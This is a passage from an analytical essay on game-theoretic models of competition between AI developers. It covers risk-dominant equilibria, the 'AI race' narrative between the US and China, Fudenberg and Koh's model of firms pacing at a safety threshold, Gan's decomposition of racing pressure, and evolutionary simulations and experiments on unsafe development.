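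Now suppose that each developer has only a private estimate of x, with a small random error. A developer whose estimate is 4 knows that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so it expects the rival to restrain with a probability of at least one half. At even odds, restraint earns 5.5 + x on average and racing earns 6.5, so restraint is better whenever x is above 1. The developer would therefore also restrain at an estimate somewhat below 4. Its rival can work this out and will restrain at a slightly lower estimate still, and the same reasoning repeats down to 1. At −2, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, and similar reasoning shows that developers will race at estimates from there up to 1. Developers therefore restrain if their estimate is above 1 and race if it is below, however small the errors are.

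A developer right at this dividing line acts as though its rival were equally likely to race or show restraint. Tiny private doubts therefore lead both developers to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in the original example is mutual racing. If the other payoffs stay fixed, the payoff for joint restraint has to rise from 10 to above 12 before the theory predicts restraint. Mutual restraint has to be better for both developers than mutual racing by enough to make up for the risk of restraining alone.

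Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the method to currency crises in 1998 and surveyed it in *Global Games: Theory and Applications* (2003). They emphasised that the result can disappear when people have good public information. If developers rely mostly on published test results, each can predict fairly well what the other thinks, and both equilibria can return. Published evidence of danger could then support a shared expectation of either restraint or racing.

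Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested a related game in the laboratory in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). When the information was public, groups soon settled on a common cut-off and were somewhat more willing to take the joint risk than the coin-toss rule predicts. The rule may therefore slightly underestimate people's willingness to take such risks, though students playing for small sums are in a very different position from companies paying for data centres.

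### Talk of an "AI race"

Politicians and executives often describe AI development as a race between the United States and China, and describing it that way might help make it one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both the narrative and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue between companies less likely.

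Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this with approval. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives some of the evidence. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and in its five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone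 has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The article also describes how Americans have used the story. It cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Officials have used the same reasoning to justify speed. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users.

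The prophecy fulfils itself only if China responds by racing, however, and the evidence for that is thinner. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer about a remark she heard at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. A Chinese participant said the new US AI plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, because the plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance. This is how the loop would work, but it is a single remark, and Sacks is a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which suggests that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

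Export controls could also turn a country into the rival that others believe it to be. Merton described white trade unionists who excluded black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few job options besides replacing strikers, and strikebreaking by black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. Similarly, a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to build its own chip industry and less to lose by competing. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made part of this argument when he said that Chinese AI should run on American chips because the alternative would encourage China to make its own.

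Others think the competition is real regardless of what people call it. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he thinks that the race between the superpowers largely explains why Washington leaves the companies unregulated, and that controlling them would require an agreement with China. American fears also had some basis from the start, since they date from 2017, when China's government announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

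Ó hÉigeartaigh titled an essay for The Wire China *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. What these companies believe about China can affect how they treat one another. In the five-developer example, a developer is better off restraining itself only if the chance that all four rivals restrain themselves is above 2/3. If it is certain that one of them, in China, will race, that chance is zero, so racing is the better choice however much it trusts the other three. This fits Amodei's remark at Davos that he and Hassabis could work things out between themselves if China could not get the chips. This belief about China matters less if the Chinese developer is too far behind to spoil the benefits of restraint.

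In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) makes a more basic objection, that people may be racing even though it is not in their interest. She imagines cities rushing to bring wooden horses inside their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city gains nothing by having the biggest horse if it is full of soldiers. In the two-developer example, Grace questions whether racing is better than restraint (5 against 1) even when the rival races. If it isn't, expecting a rival to race doesn't justify racing. She also complains that people stop trying to coordinate with their rivals when they assume nothing could persuade those rivals to stop racing.

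Katzke and Futerman report that some advocates of racing for superintelligence already call the contest inevitable and cooperation naive. If China does start to race, both these advocates and their critics will say they predicted it, and the critics will argue that such talk provoked it. The outcome alone could not show who was right. Records of what Chinese officials planned before they reacted to American policy would be better evidence.

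### When hope isn't enough

Suppose two developers face a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer whose rival holds back earns 11 by racing and 8 by also holding back. If each were certain that the other would hold back, both would race, and both would be wrong. Merton called a prediction that defeats itself in this way a "suicidal prophecy".

One developer's confidence that the other will restrain is not enough either, even in an assurance game. Suppose developer A is initially 70% confident that B will restrain, B is 60% confident that A will, and the payoff for racing alone is again 8. In the first period A restrains and earns 1, while B races and earns 8. A's confidence then falls to 64% and B's rises to 64%. Both are now below the 2/3 needed for restraint, so both race from then on.

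A would do better if its confidence fell more slowly when B raced. Suppose its 70% confidence rests on 100 earlier periods instead of 10, so that a few periods of racing by B barely lower it. A then keeps restraining while B races, and after three periods B's confidence has risen to 69% and B restrains as well. By then A has lost 4 per period, or 12 in total, compared with racing throughout, but it gains 5 in every later period, so it is ahead after three more. This works only because B prefers mutual restraint once it trusts A. If B earned 11 by racing while A restrained, it would keep racing for as long as A restrained.

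### Trust ahead of the evidence

Holding on to such confidence may be useful, but it may not be reasonable. The mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He gave the example of a shipowner who persuades himself that an ageing ship is seaworthy and lets it sail. It sinks with everyone aboard, and Clifford holds the owner responsible for the deaths, as University of Notre Dame's *Take a Leap of Faith* recounts. A chief executive who holds back a model because she would like to believe that her rivals will do the same is similarly relying on a wish rather than evidence. Her investors may lose money, and the public may be harmed if a less careful company gets ahead.

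James wrote "The Will to Believe" partly in reply to Clifford. He accepted that people should usually wait for evidence about nature, where they are "recorders, not makers, of the truth". But he thought it absurd to forbid faith in a fact when the faith can help to create it. This distinction is useful for developers because what a rival will do depends partly on what others expect of it, while believing that a model is safe does not make it safe. James's argument therefore does not justify a developer in trusting its own model without evidence, as Clifford's shipowner trusted his ship.

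James also pointed out that a person who has to act cannot avoid risk by suspending judgment. A developer must choose how fast to move while it waits for evidence. In the two-developer example, if it treats its rival as equally likely to race or show restraint, it races, and its rival sees it race. Clifford's rule should also apply to fear, since the belief that a rival will race needs evidence just as the belief that it will show restraint does.

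A developer can take a chance on a rival without believing more than the evidence supports, so Clifford would have no objection. It can keep its confidence at 60% and still try one period of restraint as an experiment, which leaves it only 0.4 worse off on average. Mutual restraint is worth 5 more to the developer than mutual racing, so the experiment is worthwhile if it raises the chance of mutual restraint in one later period, in place of mutual racing, by more than 8 percentage points.

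Trust can also change what the trusted person wants. James observed that whether you like me often depends on whether I meet you halfway and show that I expect you to like me. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed a similar idea in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995). Most people want others to think well of them. Visibly relying on someone shows a good opinion of them, which they would lose by proving unreliable. So even a fairly selfish person has a reason to prove trustworthy once trusted. Victoria McGeer, in *Trust, Hope and Empowerment* (2008), thought the effect could go deeper, because trust can give people a better idea of what they are capable of and make them want to live up to it.

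Responses of this kind could help even in a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone earns a developer 11, but the esteem lost by betraying a trusting rival reduces that payoff by more than 1, restraint becomes the best response to restraint, and the game becomes an assurance game.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust* (2007), Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo found that people were more likely to honour trust when they thought the other player expected them to. But people who intend to be fair may assume that others expect them to be. In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Ellingsen and colleagues told players what their partners had actually expected and found almost no relationship between those expectations and the players' behaviour.

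It is even harder to tell whether companies respond to trust. Shareholders would lose little personal esteem if their company betrayed a rival's trust, but executives and researchers could lose the respect of others, especially in their own field. They can respond to trust only if they can see it and it seems to reflect a good opinion of them. If a developer slows down because it has run short of chips, its rivals have no reason to take the slowdown as a sign of trust.

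## When slower development sustains itself

Two companies that don't care about trust or esteem may still keep to a slower pace if each expects the other to speed up as soon as it does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that only maximise profit would develop AI at a safe speed without a government making them. The paper dates from September 2026, the same month Amodei called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never start again. In the new model, a firm can change speed at any time, so it can slow down, watch its rival, and race again if it has to.

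### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and its surrounding institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits permanently. The hazard is the rate at which the disaster arrives, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard may grow as the leading firm gets further past the threshold, and it persists during a pause until the threshold catches up with that firm.

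Before any disaster, firm i earns exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ) per unit of time, where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's lowers it at rate β, but α is larger, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate r. A firm that paces moves at speed g along the threshold, where there is no danger.

Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the actual hazard. In their worked example it is 0.9, and a constant hazard of that size gives a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

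### Slowing together and slowing alone

A firm that slows from full speed to g loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth if its rival slows too. If it slows alone, it loses (1 − g)α, because its rival's faster progress keeps reducing its profits. These two amounts are the cutoffs between three regions. The middle column uses the values in Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
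|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the last region, a leader prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

At 0.9, the example falls in the middle region, where the danger is large enough for the firms to prefer slowing down together but too small for either to slow down alone. Suppose r = 3, and values are expressed as multiples of a firm's current rate of profit. From a tie at the threshold, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.400, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9, or 0.345. Each firm would be about 16% better off if both paced.

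Fudenberg and Koh then put one firm on the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If it paces while the follower races, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then paces too, the leader's payoff is 0.370, compared with 0.3448 from racing all along. But if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396. That is only 1.5% less than it would get from racing all along, but a leader that expects this loss won't slow down. This is the assurance game again, because the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

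There is also a limit to how long a leader will wait for a follower to catch up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold that is more than about 0.29 ahead races on even if it is certain that the follower would pace after catching up. A close rival is easier to cooperate with in this model, because the leader gives up little by letting it catch up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a close rival was more dangerous because it tempted the leader to cut corners.

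Faster safety research favours pacing because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. If the hazard stays constant at 0.9, always racing stops being an equilibrium once g is above 0.55, and pacing stops being one if g falls below 0.1. If the hazard instead grows with distance from the threshold, and grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Patience also favours pacing in that case, because the worst danger comes late in a race and an impatient firm largely ignores it.

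### Why neither firm speeds up

Suppose each of the two firms had to choose one speed permanently, with a constant hazard of 0.9. A firm would earn 0.417 by racing and 0.400 by pacing if its rival always paced, and 0.345 by racing and only 0.256 by pacing if its rival always raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms would race.

The firms can avoid a race because they can respond to each other. Under a rule game theorists call a grim trigger, each firm develops slowly as long as both always have, and races forever once either speeds up. A firm that speeds up gets a payoff of 0.345 instead of 0.400 if its rival notices at once.

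The threat works only if the other firm would carry it out, even though racing exposes that firm to disaster too. Fudenberg and Koh show that it would. Falling one unit of capability behind where racing would have taken it lowers the logarithm of a firm's profit by α = 2. It lowers the firm's cumulative hazard (the negative logarithm of its chance of survival) by at most 0.9/(1 − g) = 1.8. The lost profit outweighs the added safety, so a firm does best to race once its rival is racing. They prove that this threat can sustain permanent pacing from a tie if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing.

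The same threat can also sustain less safe forms of cooperation, so firms that can cooperate will not necessarily choose the safest one. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium for two sufficiently patient firms facing a constant hazard. The firms take turns racing, accept the resulting danger, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies usually have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L. A new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after L units of time. A firm can therefore race for that long before its rival can see it, and build a lead of (1 − g)L that it keeps even after the rival starts racing.

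They write B(L) for the value of racing against a firm that goes on pacing until it finds out. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula comes to

B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L).

Pacing is an equilibrium as long as B(L) is no more than the 0.400 that joint pacing yields. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61, the longest at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

That is 0.61 units of the model's time, which do not correspond to years. One unit is the time two racing firms take to multiply their profits by 2.7. Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers so that the example would fall between the cutoffs.

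Even a lag below 0.61 raises how confident a firm must be that its rival will pace before it will pace too. If each firm decides at the outset either to race or to pace until it sees its rival racing, the same profit formula gives the break-even level of confidence.

| Lag | Racing against a firm that paces until it finds out | Pacing against a racer until one finds out | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|
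| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.290 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.269 | 94% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.265 | 100% |

With no lag, a firm risks nothing by starting slowly, because it can match a racing rival immediately. At a lag of 0.5, joint pacing is still an equilibrium, but a firm needs to be almost sure its rival will also start slowly. Secrecy therefore undermines restraint at lags well short of those that would make it impossible.

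Firms can tolerate more secrecy when AI is more dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing survives a lag of at most 0.09, and with a hazard of 0.8, at most 0.35. From 1 upwards it survives any lag, because a firm does best to pace whether or not it could get away with racing. Secrecy is therefore a problem when AI is dangerous enough to make restraint worthwhile but not dangerous enough to deter a firm that could race undetected.

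Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company. This seems to conflict with the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, in which publishing capabilities could make a race more dangerous. But developers in those models choose their safety level once, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model they can respond to what they learn, and the threat depends on information about a rival.

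However, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Two firms that expect each other to race will race even if each can see everything the other builds. The lag model also excludes any harm from a hidden AI model before its release. If internal models can cause disasters, racing in secret is less profitable than B(L) indicates, and more dangerous for everyone else.

### What restraint needs in order to last

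The theory of repeated games gives more general conditions for cooperation without an enforcer. The parties must care enough about the future, find out about cheating, and have a response to it that they would really carry out. Outsiders must also be unable to spoil the arrangement.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer earns 10 if both restrain, 5 if both race, and 11 if it races alone. Now the developers play every six months and value each period's earnings at δ times those of the period before. If cheating sets off permanent racing from the next period, restraint holds when 10 ≥ 11(1 − δ) + 5δ, or δ ≥ 1/6. If the rival needs k periods to detect cheating, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/6. With δ = 0.9, restraint holds if detection takes up to 17 periods, or eight and a half years.

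This is far too generous for AI, because in the simple repeated game a cheater loses its whole advantage as soon as its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cheater keeps its lead. If that lead lets it earn 8 instead of 5 in the race that follows, the limit drops from 17 periods to 10. If the cheater earns 10 or more, it won't be deterred, however patient it is. Whether slower development sustains itself therefore depends heavily on whether a few months' head start in AI lasts, which is an open question.

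Patience also matters. In the example with hidden models, raising the discount rate r from 2 to 4 cuts the longest tolerable lag from 0.98 to 0.44. Companies that have borrowed or promised large sums may act as if they had a high discount rate, because they need revenue soon. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the capital behind the AI companies "bets on speed", and that nobody can take back the part already built.

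A response must also come in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, in which either might secretly resume development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it would advance. The follower would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumed two years later.

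The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile when the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start.

The limit comes sooner for rivals that are more alike. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is discouraging for companies, since the leading ones are more alike than the two countries in the example. But a company should find it easier to inspect a competitor in the same country than a government does to inspect a foreign power, and even hostile powers have allowed inspections. *Who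 Can Say No?* cites 1987, when Washington and Moscow opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors.

The condition about outsiders may be the hardest to meet. Fudenberg and Koh model an industry with two firms that no third firm can enter. If a third company raced, it would eventually pass the safety threshold whatever the first two did, and they would be in the same position as the leader facing a committed racer.

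The leaders do have some time before this happens. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lead because a follower learns from the leader's advances. In Gan's calibration, those advances account for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but this contribution disappears as the gap closes. These figures are judgments built into a scenario, and nobody has measured them.

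### How much of the pressure an agreement could remove

Fudenberg and Koh describe when restraint can hold, but their numbers are too abstract to indicate how strong the pressure to race is. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to divide that pressure into parts. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They keep to that share from the time AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. One company wins a commercial prize, and each year of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all three have.

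A company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough cumulative hazard, about 8.3 percentage points when all three companies race. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of those points, since everyone prefers profits sooner. Another 0.50 come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, because each company counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

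A rule that sets one speed for all three companies eliminates the second and third parts. The companies arrive together, so none gains a head start, and they weigh the whole hazard because they all slow down together. Only the 0.25 for discounting remains, so the rule removes about 97% of the pressure.

| What still pushes companies to race | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
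|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, externality and contest | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Discounting only (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this due to ending the contest depends on whether the externality is removed first. If the externality remains, ending the contest lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement. If the externality is already gone, ending the contest accounts for only 39%. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters so much because a company that counts only a third of the hazard gives everything it gains from speed, including its odds of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

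The ideal rule is close to a halt of several years, which companies might not accept. If they can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. If one company alone adopts the ideal share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

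The chance of catastrophe in a race also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

Promising more safety work does not replace a limit on speed. If all companies raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be 4%.

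Much of this depends on assumptions. Gan takes both the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on research. The 7.5 points for the contest are therefore what remains after the other two parts are counted, and they provide little evidence of how much customers reward speed. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, ending the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement when it comes first, 20% when it comes second, and 44% on average. If the chance is below about 11.8%, the method fails because discounting and the externality alone would make companies spend more than 50% of their computing power on research.

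Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report medians of only 5 to 10%, but those figures don't assume a race at full speed, so the number relevant to the model should be higher. Gan's study is also a working paper, and Anthropic's Claude helped derive its algebra and write its code, though Gan says he checked the output.

Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common speed would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it. This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Koh, because the companies in Gan's model choose only once and cannot respond to each other. His model measures the gain from breaking the pledge, which a threat of renewed racing would have to outweigh. Whether the threat is strong enough depends on how quickly rivals find out and how long a secret lead lasts.

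### The danger in the threat

Under a grim trigger, each firm holds back because the other threatens to race forever if it doesn't, which is the outcome everyone wants to avoid. If the threat fails and the firms race under a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster passes one half after 0.77 units of time and keeps rising towards certainty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms lose only their profits in a disaster, but everyone else would bear most of the harm from the punishment the two companies had agreed on.

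Racing could also harm safety research. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time and money from this research and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research proceeds at a fixed speed even when firms race. If racing instead pushed g below 0.1 in the example with a constant hazard, the firms could not return to pacing even if both regretted leaving it.

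A developer might therefore prefer to promise that it will never retaliate. This promise is safe when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, because the rival will pace anyway. In the middle region, however, a rival that knows it will never face retaliation earns 0.417 by racing and 0.400 by pacing, so it races. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if firms count society's losses as well as their own, but this helps most when both firms do. If only one developer is horrified by the prospect of a race, the other finds its threat to retaliate less believable.

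False alarms are a more practical worry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may learn of a rival's progress late, but they never misread it. Real developers could mistake a burst of hiring or a model that turns out better than expected for a sign that a rival is secretly racing. Suppose that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each six-month period of restraint carries a 5% chance of such a mistake. If one mistake starts permanent racing, restraint has a 36% chance of lasting ten years. With δ = 0.9, the developers earn an average of 8.4 per period instead of 10.

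They do much better if they replace the grim trigger with a far milder punishment, racing for one period after an alarm and then going back to restraint. Their average rises to 9.8, and the threat still deters cheating because a cheater gains 1 at once but loses about 4 from the race that follows.

In AI, though, even a short race may be hard to undo. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms that race for 0.12 units of time get so far past the safety threshold that they would rather race forever than wait for safety to catch up. A developer can prevent some false alarms by investigating before it responds, but investigating adds to the lag. If models stay hidden for 0.5 units and the firms can tolerate a lag of 0.61, they have only 0.11 left to find out whether the alarm is real.

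## How developers react to a rival's last move: simulations and experiments

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model work out the best reply to anything a rival might do. People often follow simpler rules, such as responding to the rival's last move or copying what seems to be working for others. Evolutionary game theory studies how such rules fare against one another. Each player follows a fixed rule instead of calculating a best reply, and rules with higher payoffs become more common.

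Han, Pereira and colleagues applied this method to an AI race in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, two teams choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development costs c and moves a team one step forward. Unsafe development costs nothing extra and moves the team s steps, where s > 1. The teams share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. If nobody detects unsafe work, the payoffs are as follows.

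| What a team earns per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| If it is safe | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| If it is unsafe | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a safe team earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns 2.4 and 2 respectively, so it earns more in every round whatever the rival does. The first team to complete W steps also wins a prize B, which the two split if they tie. But a team that always develops unsafely has a probability q of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A team that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

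In Han and colleagues' model, each player follows one of three rules. It can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying whatever the rival did in the previous round. From time to time, one player in a population of 100 compares its earnings with another's and adopts that player's rule with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other player earns and β is the strength of imitation. With β at 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more about 73% of the time. Players also occasionally try a rule at random. Over a long run, the population spends most of its time following the rules that spread best.

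### Where safe conduct loses

In a short race for a very large prize, the market earnings hardly matter. Suppose two safe teams split the prize and each earns 1 per round from it. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − q, so each earns s(1 − q) per round on average. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2s(1 − q) on average, while the safe team gets nothing.

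Both teams are better off if both are safe when s(1 − q) < 1, which at s = 1.5 means a risk q above 33%. But safe conduct spreads only if it is risk-dominant, meaning that it does better than unsafe conduct against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires 3s(1 − q) < 1, or a risk above 78% at the same s. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct takes over even though all the teams would earn more if they were all safe.

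Under the same payoffs, a team facing a risk of up to 67% does better by being unsafe even if its rival is safe, so most of this range is a prisoner's dilemma. From 67% to 78%, it is an assurance game in which unsafe development is the less risky choice for a team that doesn't know what its rival will do.

Copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race. A conditionally safe team that meets an unsafe one falls behind in the first round. It then matches the unsafe team's speed but, as in the repeated games, this doesn't remove the cheater's head start, so the unsafe team still takes the whole prize.

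A harsher reply works better in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), where a safe team can slow an unsafe rival by slowing itself equally, for instance by reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. If the sanction is severe enough to stop both teams, safe conduct spreads at any risk above 33%, and the gap closes. But few AI developers could stop a rival this way without a regulator's help.

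Copying matters more when the prize is so far off that teams care mainly about each round's earnings. If nobody detects unsafe work, the conditionally safe rule then beats the always-unsafe one at any risk above 25%, while the always-safe rule needs a risk above 64%. Two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones when the risk is below 50%, so between 25% and 50% copying makes the teams more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking. But they measure social welfare by the teams' average earnings, which leaves out harm to the public from a disaster. Counting that harm would widen the range of risks in which safe conduct is better for society but loses to unsafe conduct.

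In a short race, unsafe conduct takes over at higher levels of risk when there are more competitors. With five teams, the limit rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize.

Unsafe conduct also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found much less of it when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. When they put the players on a regular grid, each with the same number of neighbours, almost nothing changed. The leading AI developers nearly all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model. They are also too few to resemble a population of 100 that gradually shifts towards more successful strategies, so the thresholds are more useful for showing the direction of the incentives than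 for predicting what a particular company will do.

### People in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants recruited online played a version of this race, each acting for a company competing for technological supremacy. The payoffs per round were the same as in the example (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2), and a player advanced 1 step with a safe move or 1.5 with an unsafe one. After each round from the fifth on, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

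The winner could then lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who won a nine-round race with three unsafe moves had a 20% chance of losing everything. The loser always kept its earnings from the rounds.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses: that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. Players in both groups made unsafe moves about 56% of the time, and their choices in an earlier gambling task did not predict how they raced. The researchers added the 10% group later, after people did not behave as their model predicted. That group made unsafe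 moves 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two. People therefore responded to the size of the risk, but not to the difference between 60% and 90%.

An exploratory analysis, a search for patterns that had not been predicted, covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. If a player's own last move was safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of playing unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61). If that player would otherwise have played unsafe half the time, they would now do so about 65% of the time.

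An effect of this size is too small to start a spiral of unsafe moves. Suppose both players are unsafe 50% of the time after a safe move by the rival and 65% of the time after an unsafe one. One extra unsafe move then makes the rival's next move 15 percentage points likelier to be unsafe, but the first player's reply only about 2 points likelier. Unsafe play settles at about 59% of moves, close to the rate among the participants. If each player always copied the other's last move, one unsafe move would keep prompting another until the race ended.

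Even the 0.61 may be too high. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a statistical model that allows some pairs to be generally less safe than others. In that model, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). They also warn against interpreting these figures as causal, because the two players in a pair share a history, any part of which may have influenced both.

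The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate goes in the opposite direction, with those further ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment provides only modest support for the idea that fear of falling behind drives people to take risks, though that may well be true.

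### What the payoffs recommended

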